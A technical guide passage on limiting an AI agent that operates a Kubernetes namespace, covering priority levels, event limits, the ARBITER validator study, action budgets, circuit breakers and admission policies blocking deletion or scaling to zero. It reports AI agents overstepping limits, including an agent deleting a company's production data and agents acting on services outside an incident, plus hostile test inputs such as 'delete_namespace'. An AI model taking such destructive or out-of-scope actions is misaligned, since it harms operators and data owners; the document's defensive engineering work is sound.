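kind: PriorityLevelConfiguration
metadata:
  name: agents
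spec:
  type: Limited
  limited:
    nominalConcurrencyShares: 5
    borrowingLimitPercent: 0
    limitResponse:
      type: Queue
      queuing: {queues: 16, handSize: 4, queueLengthLimit: 10}
---
apiVersion: flowcontrol.apiserver.k8s.io/v1
kind: FlowSchema
metadata:
  name: agents
spec:
  matchingPrecedence: 8000
  priorityLevelConfiguration: {name: agents}
  distinguisherMethod: {type: ByUser}
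  rules:
  - subjects:
    - kind: ServiceAccount
      serviceAccount: {name: deployer, namespace: agent-home}
    - kind: Group
      group: {name: "system:serviceaccounts:agent-dev"}
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["*"]
      resources: ["*"]
      verbs: ["*"]
      namespaces: ["*"]
      clusterScope: true
    nonResourceRules:
    - nonResourceURLs: ["*"]
      verbs: ["*"]
```

The precedence of 8000 matters because the default rule for ServiceAccounts has 9000 and would otherwise match first. The number of seats depends on the shares of all levels. If the server has $S$ seats in total, a level with $s_i$ shares gets

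$$S_i = S \times \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

Suppose the server has 600 seats, the agents' level has 5 shares, and the other levels have 245 shares together. The agents' level then gets 600 × 5 ÷ 250 = 12 seats. Levels can normally borrow unused seats from each other, but this level has a borrowing limit of zero, so it cannot exceed 12.

If the agent sends 100 simple reads at once, 12 start immediately and the four queues assigned to it hold up to 40 more. If none of the earlier requests finishes in time, the server rejects at least 48 with status 429. The agent should then wait before retrying, with a longer pause after each failure, because immediate retries would prolong the congestion.

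The seats limit simultaneous work, not the number of requests per day. If each request occupies one seat for 50 milliseconds, 12 seats can handle 240 requests a second. In an example from the Kubernetes documentation, a request for a long list of events occupies 10 seats for a minute. Only one such request fits into 12 seats at a time, so the agent could complete about one a minute. The agent can reduce this load by requesting long lists in pages, or by opening a watch instead of repeatedly requesting the same list, for example while it waits for a rollout. A watch occupies a seat only during its initial burst of data.

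A simpler method, also in the documentation, is to send unwanted requests to the built-in "catch-all" level. That level has a very small share too, but it has no queue, so even a short burst from the agent would cause rejections.

A separate level has several limits:

- It covers only requests from the accounts it names. After the agent creates the CronJob, built-in controllers create the Jobs and pods under their own accounts and at their own priority level.
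- It doesn't cover some long-running requests, such as following a pod's log or running a command in a container.
- The seats apply to each API server separately. With three servers, the agents' level could use 36.
- Both objects are cluster-scoped, and the agent must not be able to change them. If someone deletes the FlowSchema, the agent's requests return to "workload-low".

OpenAI's postmortem doesn't mention Priority and Fairness and gives no request rates, so it can't show whether a small share for the telemetry service would have prevented the outage, or what threshold other clusters should use. An administrator can measure an agent's load by giving it a separate FlowSchema. The metric "apiserver_flowcontrol_current_executing_seats" shows how many seats the agent's requests occupy, and "apiserver_flowcontrol_rejected_requests_total" shows how many requests the server has rejected. A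 week of measurements during normal work is a reasonable basis for choosing the agent's share.

### Limits on events

Kubernetes reports failures and other changes in short records called events. If the agent deploys a faulty program to many pods, repeated crashes can produce a large number of them. The EventRateLimit admission controller can limit how fast the API server accepts events, but not other requests. Its configuration format is still in alpha (v1alpha1).

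According to Kubernetes' *Event Rate Limit Configuration (v1alpha1)*, an administrator can limit events for the whole server, for each namespace, for each user, or for each combination of source and object. Each limit has a burst size and a rate. With a burst of 10 and a rate of 3 per second, the server accepts 10 events at once and 3 more every second, or at most 190 in the first minute.

A per-namespace limit suits agent-dev better than a per-user one, because controllers and nodes write most events under their own accounts. But the configuration has no field for naming a particular namespace, so the same limit would apply to all of them. A strict limit could also discard the FailedCreate event, where the agent can read why its pods are missing.

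## The ARBITER experiment: checking a proposed change against the quota

A quota blocks pods only after the agent has changed its Deployment. Software placed between the agent and the cluster can check a proposed change against the remaining quota first, and drop the change if it doesn't fit. *ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a controller that does this and tests it on a live cluster. A language model may propose a repair, but separate code controls whether it runs.

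### Four actions with fixed budgets

ARBITER looks for a repair when an application misses a latency target, for instance that 99% of requests finish within 300 milliseconds. It then works as follows:

1. The controller writes a short description of the problem: which service is slow, where its requests spend their time, how busy the nodes are and what changed recently.
2. A planner answers with one action on one target. The planner is either a set of fixed rules or a language model, and neither can write to the cluster.
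3. A validator checks the action's form, its target and its size.
4. Just before execution, the controller checks the current state of the cluster. This includes the free quota in the namespace, the disruption budget if a pod is to be evicted, and the number of other repairs in progress.
5. The controller makes the change. If it has added a replica or CPU, it also watches the pods and restores the old figures if they stop being ready.

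The planner can choose from four actions:

| Action | Effect | Budget for one action |
|---|---|---|
| scale_out | adds a replica to a Deployment | 1 replica |
| resize_cpu | raises the CPU figures in a Deployment's template | 0.1 CPU |
| deschedule_one | evicts a pod so that a replacement can start elsewhere | 1 eviction |
| rollback_canary | returns a Deployment to its earlier image | no added capacity |

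The list has no action for deleting a workload or lowering its replica count. By contrast, KubeIntellect, the system by Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini, supports operations such as draining nodes and deleting all pods in a namespace.

If a planner asked ARBITER to raise the worker Deployment from 2 replicas to 50, the validator would deny the request because it adds 48 replicas and the budget allows only one per action. Fourteen approved actions in a row would still bring the Deployment to 16 workers and fill the quota in agent-dev. ARBITER slows this down by suppressing a duplicate plan while one for the same target and action is in progress, but the quota is still what limits the total.

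### What an earlier quota check adds

Suppose 16 workers fill the quota and the planner proposes a seventeenth. Without an earlier check, the Deployment would stay set to 17 replicas, and the missing pod could use up a later quota increase. ARBITER's check leaves the Deployment at 16. The controller also stores each plan and its status as an object in the cluster, so an operator can look for the blocked change in one place.

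The check can prevent more damage when the planner proposes a resize, because ARBITER changes the Deployment's template and Kubernetes then replaces every pod. Suppose agent-dev has 14 workers that each request 500m of CPU, for a total of 7 of the 8 CPUs in the quota. At 600m each, they would need 8.4 CPUs. Only 13 of the new pods would fit, so a repair meant to speed up the service would leave it with one fewer replica.

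To detect that the change would exceed the quota, the check has to multiply the increase by the number of pods. Here, 14 × 0.1 is 1.4 CPUs, and only 1 CPU is free. A check that compared only the nominal 0.1 CPU with the free quota would approve the change. The paper gives no formula for ARBITER's check, so anyone who copies the design should test it on a Deployment with several replicas.

The API server's quota check is still necessary because ARBITER reads the quota and changes the Deployment in separate steps, and another pod can take the free capacity in between. The API server enforces the cap in that case, and also for changes that don't go through ARBITER.

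### What the tests measured

Habibi and Leon-Garcia ran each main condition five times on a four-node cluster. Their main test application imitates a social network and has about 25 services. For comparison, they used Kubernetes' HorizontalPodAutoscaler (HPA), which adds replicas when CPU use rises.

In the first test they replaced a service's image with a faulty one, so the right repair was to restore the old image. ARBITER ran with its fixed rules here, not with a language model. The load generator sent 400 requests a second:

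| Faulty image | HPA | ARBITER |
|---|---|---|
| Burns CPU | scaled the faulty image to 5 replicas in every run | restored the old image in every run, after 79 seconds on average |
| Only adds a delay | made no repair; the service handled 183 requests a second | restored the old image in every run, after 80 seconds on average; 398 requests a second |

With the image that burns CPU, the HPA and ARBITER both kept throughput at almost 400 requests a second. An operator who looked only at throughput would have thought both had fixed the problem, although the HPA had increased the number of faulty pods fivefold. A quota wouldn't have prevented this if the namespace had room for five replicas.

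A language model controlled a live repair in only one of the tests. The researchers put CPU pressure on the node running an inner service, and users noticed the delay at the front end. Anthropic's Sonnet model chose the inner service in all five runs, as did the fixed rules. This result probably overstates the model's ability, because the test software would have rejected any attempt to scale or resize a different service. Latency was also worse with Sonnet, with a median 99th percentile of 4.39 seconds, compared with 2.39 with the fixed rules and 3.12 with the HPA. The paper suggests that the model's response time contributed to the difference.

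In another test, ARBITER evicted a pod to move it away from a busy neighbor on its node. It completed the eviction in all five runs, but latency was slightly higher than with the HPA, and the paper claims no advantage in this test. A separate test with up to 5,000 simulated nodes measured scheduling, not repairs.

#### The validator's record

The researchers also replayed recorded problem descriptions to three Anthropic models without changing a cluster. For ten descriptions of faulty images, all three models chose the rollback every time. The validator allowed 77 of the 78 recorded answers, some of which were to earlier versions of the prompt. It denied the other because it asked for three replicas, two more than the budget.

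The researchers then gave the validator 11 hostile or malformed inputs, such as an unknown action called "delete_namespace", a request for 99 replicas and an empty answer. None got through. This is good evidence that the limits work as written, since comparing 99 with 1 doesn't depend on a model's judgment. It is little evidence of how often a model would propose something harmful in daily use, because most of the 78 answers concerned a few similar problems.

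These figures also don't measure the effect of the quota check, which ARBITER runs later, just before execution. Habibi and Leon-Garcia report no runs with that check switched off and no count of the plans it blocked. Its benefit is plausible given how Kubernetes works, but they don't measure it.

Every plan in the live tests also required approval. To keep the runs comparable, the test software approved each plan that had passed the validator. The experiment therefore did not test an agent that acts without approval or a person's judgment of its plans.

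### Budgets for the whole agent

ARBITER's budgets limit the size of each change but not the number of changes. Podala Narasimha proposes limiting the number by giving each agent and each session a budget for tool calls, changes within a period, model tokens and money. If the worker Deployment starts with 2 replicas and the agent may add one replica per change and make five changes an hour, the Deployment can have at most 7 replicas after the first hour. This gives an engineer time to notice a mistake before the quota is full.

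An admission policy can't enforce such a budget, because it sees one request at a time and keeps no count. Podala Narasimha puts the count in a gateway that all the agent's tool calls pass through. The gateway can also act as a circuit breaker, which stops the agent and passes the problem to a person in any of three situations:

- several repairs of the same object have failed;
- the policy rules have denied the agent repeatedly;
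- a change hasn't improved the measurement that prompted it.

His example is an agent that keeps restarting a Deployment whose real problem is a failing database. Each restart makes the outage worse. A quota doesn't stop the restarts, because the number of pods returns to the same level each time. He considers such loops the most likely harm, since they need no attacker. The framework includes no measurements to support that ranking and no suggested limits on the number of changes or failures.

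*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides some figures for setting a budget. In its experiment, ten repair methods, nine of which used a language model, looked after live applications while about sixty faults appeared in an hour. The software started each agent every two minutes. With one of the two models tested, no method averaged more than 5.3 changes per start in any ten-minute period, so a budget of 50 changes in two minutes would have stopped almost nothing with that model.

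A very tight circuit breaker can also stop a useful repair. In one of these runs, the coding agent Claude Code tried two configuration changes that didn't help and a third that the policy layer rejected. It then chose the correct rollback, but too late. A breaker set to three failures would have stopped it just before the rollback. Handing the problem to a person at that point is still reasonable if someone is available to take over.

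### When more capacity is the wrong repair

A budget keeps an unnecessary increase small but doesn't make it a good repair. ARBITER's fixed rules provide an example. They score each candidate action by

$$\text{score} = \text{confidence} - 0.2 \times \text{cost}$$

where the cost comes from the action's budget. For a pod slowed down by a busy neighbor, adding CPU scored 0.83 and moving the pod scored 0.52. The rules would have added CPU, although the neighbor would still have been there. If the cost is simply the sum of the budget figures, 0.1 CPU costs 0.02 points and one eviction costs 0.2. Adding CPU would then win even when the planner was equally confident in both actions.

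The three language models chose to move the pod only after the researchers had added a description of that action to the prompt. The researchers had also written the information about the neighbor into the problem description by hand. In live tests on a second application, a busy neighbor appeared three times, and ARBITER added 0.1 CPU to the front end each time. The paper counts these as successful executions but doesn't report whether the service became faster.

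Such an increase can also outlast the incident. ARBITER undoes it only if the pods stop being ready, so an extra replica that starts normally but doesn't help keeps using quota. An operator who adopts this design should also have the controller undo increases that don't improve latency.

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, found similar mistakes among agents that could run kubectl commands. In one of their 90 problems, the front end of a web shop lacked a setting. The agent Stratus noticed a low memory limit on a different Deployment, took it for the cause and raised it. In another, a database had the wrong password, and agents often blamed a lack of memory despite seeing signs of a failed login. In one run, an agent mentioned the password command several times and still blamed memory.

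A shortage can also be real. Some SREGym problems combine a faulty application setting with a quota or limit that leaves the application too little CPU or memory. The agents usually found the faulty setting but almost never the resource constraint, which produced no error message. In one run, Codex found the constraint but blamed it for everything and dismissed the faulty setting. An agent in agent-dev should be able to read the quota and report that it may be too low, and an administrator should decide whether to raise it.

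#### No rate for the wrong repair

These experiments don't measure how often adding resources was the wrong repair. Clark and colleagues describe individual cases without counting them. The five wrong increases in five ARBITER runs came from the HPA, which isn't an AI agent, and the researchers had chosen a fault that would mislead it.

Averaged over three applications, no method that Tian and colleagues tested repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. The fault schedule was deliberately harsh, with about six faults active at once, so the figure doesn't predict an agent's success on a normal day. One agent directed 22% of its actions at services outside the affected area with one model, and 35% with the other. The paper doesn't separate added replicas from restarts or rollbacks.

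The same study compared how many user requests failed or were slow with each agent and with no intervention. With the model Kimi K2.5, five of the nine agents did worse than no intervention, by between 3% and 51%. With GPT-5.6 Luna, only one did, by less than 1%. Part of the difference may be chance, since each result averages only three applications, but it is still a reason to test an agent with the model it will use in production.

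Commercial and open-source tools offer little further evidence. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) examines three open-source tools and finds that none publishes a controlled comparison of results with and without the language model. Without that comparison, an operator can't tell whether the agent helped or the problem was easy.

Separating diagnosis from repair makes sense until better figures exist. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a diagnostic assistant for Kubernetes that its developers evaluated with an industrial partner. Engineers relied on its diagnoses but consistently questioned the fixes it recommended. The paper concludes that an agent should need separate authorization even to propose commands.

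### Deletions and scaling to zero

All the limits so far concern changes that use more of something. If the agent scales the web service from three replicas to zero, the service goes down, but the namespace's CPU requests fall by 0.75, and the quota allows any reduction. A LimitRange doesn't prevent the change because it checks the size of pods, and scaling to zero creates none. A PodDisruptionBudget doesn't prevent it either, because it covers evictions and not changes to a Deployment's replica count.

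An agent may have an innocent reason. For example, a developer may have asked it to free some quota for a test, and the web service looks idle at night.

The Role sketched for the agent in agent-dev has no "delete" verb, so the agent can't delete the Deployment. It can still edit the replica count. Podala Narasimha therefore proposes an admission policy that rejects both deletion and scaling to zero when the request comes from an agent's account. He calls his policies illustrative. A version for the account deployer could be:

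```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: agent-removals
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["apps"]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["UPDATE", "DELETE"]
      resources: ["deployments", "deployments/scale",
                  "statefulsets", "statefulsets/scale"]
  matchConditions:
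  - name: deployment-agent
    expression: >-
      request.userInfo.username ==
      'system:serviceaccount:agent-home:deployer'
  validations:
  - expression: "request.operation != 'DELETE'"
    message: "Ask an administrator to delete this workload."
  - expression: >-
      request.operation == 'DELETE' ||
      (has(object.spec.replicas) && object.spec.replicas >= 1)
    message: "Agents may not scale a workload to zero."
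```

Like the policy that protects quotas, this one needs a binding to take effect. The "scale" entries are necessary because "kubectl scale" changes the replica count through a subresource. The last expression also rejects requests with no replica count, since Kubernetes may omit the field from a scale request when its value is zero. Podala Narasimha's version accepts a missing count, so an administrator who copies it should first try to scale a test Deployment to zero.

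As a side effect of the rule, if a person has deliberately scaled a Deployment to zero replicas, the agent can't edit anything else in it until somebody starts it again.

A minimum of one doesn't protect a service that needs more. The agent could reduce 16 workers to one, which may be as bad as an outage. A further condition can prevent the agent from removing more than half of the replicas at once:

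```yaml
  - expression: >-
      request.operation == 'DELETE' ||
      !has(oldObject.spec.replicas) ||
      object.spec.replicas * 2 >= oldObject.spec.replicas
    message: "Agents may at most halve the replica count."
```

Going from 16 to one now takes four changes: 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the agent is also limited to three changes an hour, two workers are still running when it reaches that limit. The condition also slows down legitimate corrections. An agent that has asked for 50 replicas needs two steps to return to 16, for example 25 and then 16. For an important service, the administrator can set a higher minimum in the policy.

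The policy doesn't cover single pods, and it usually shouldn't. In SREGym, deletions made up between 5% and 11% of the agents' state-changing kubectl commands, depending on the agent and the test conditions. The paper doesn't list what they deleted. Deleting a stuck pod is a common repair, because the Deployment's controller creates a replacement. An administrator can allow pod deletion in a namespace where every important pod belongs to a Deployment or StatefulSet.

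If the agent works through a repository, Argo CD submits the change under its own account, so the policy doesn't match. A check on the repository can apply the same rules before anyone merges the change. In Podala Narasimha's framework, an agent that wants to remove a workload proposes the change in the repository and a person reviews it. If the agent tries to delete a workload directly, the API server's admission rules refuse the request in production. In development and staging, the gateway holds the request until a person approves it.

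Stored data needs stricter protection than a Deployment, which anyone can recreate from its manifest. In 2026 an AI agent deleted production data belonging to the software company PocketOS. That system didn't run on Kubernetes, but an agent allowed to delete PersistentVolumeClaims could cause a similar loss, so the agent's Role should not grant "delete" on them. For important disks, the administrator can also set the volume's reclaim policy to "Retain", which keeps the disk after someone deletes its claim. Backups should be in an account the agent has no credentials for.
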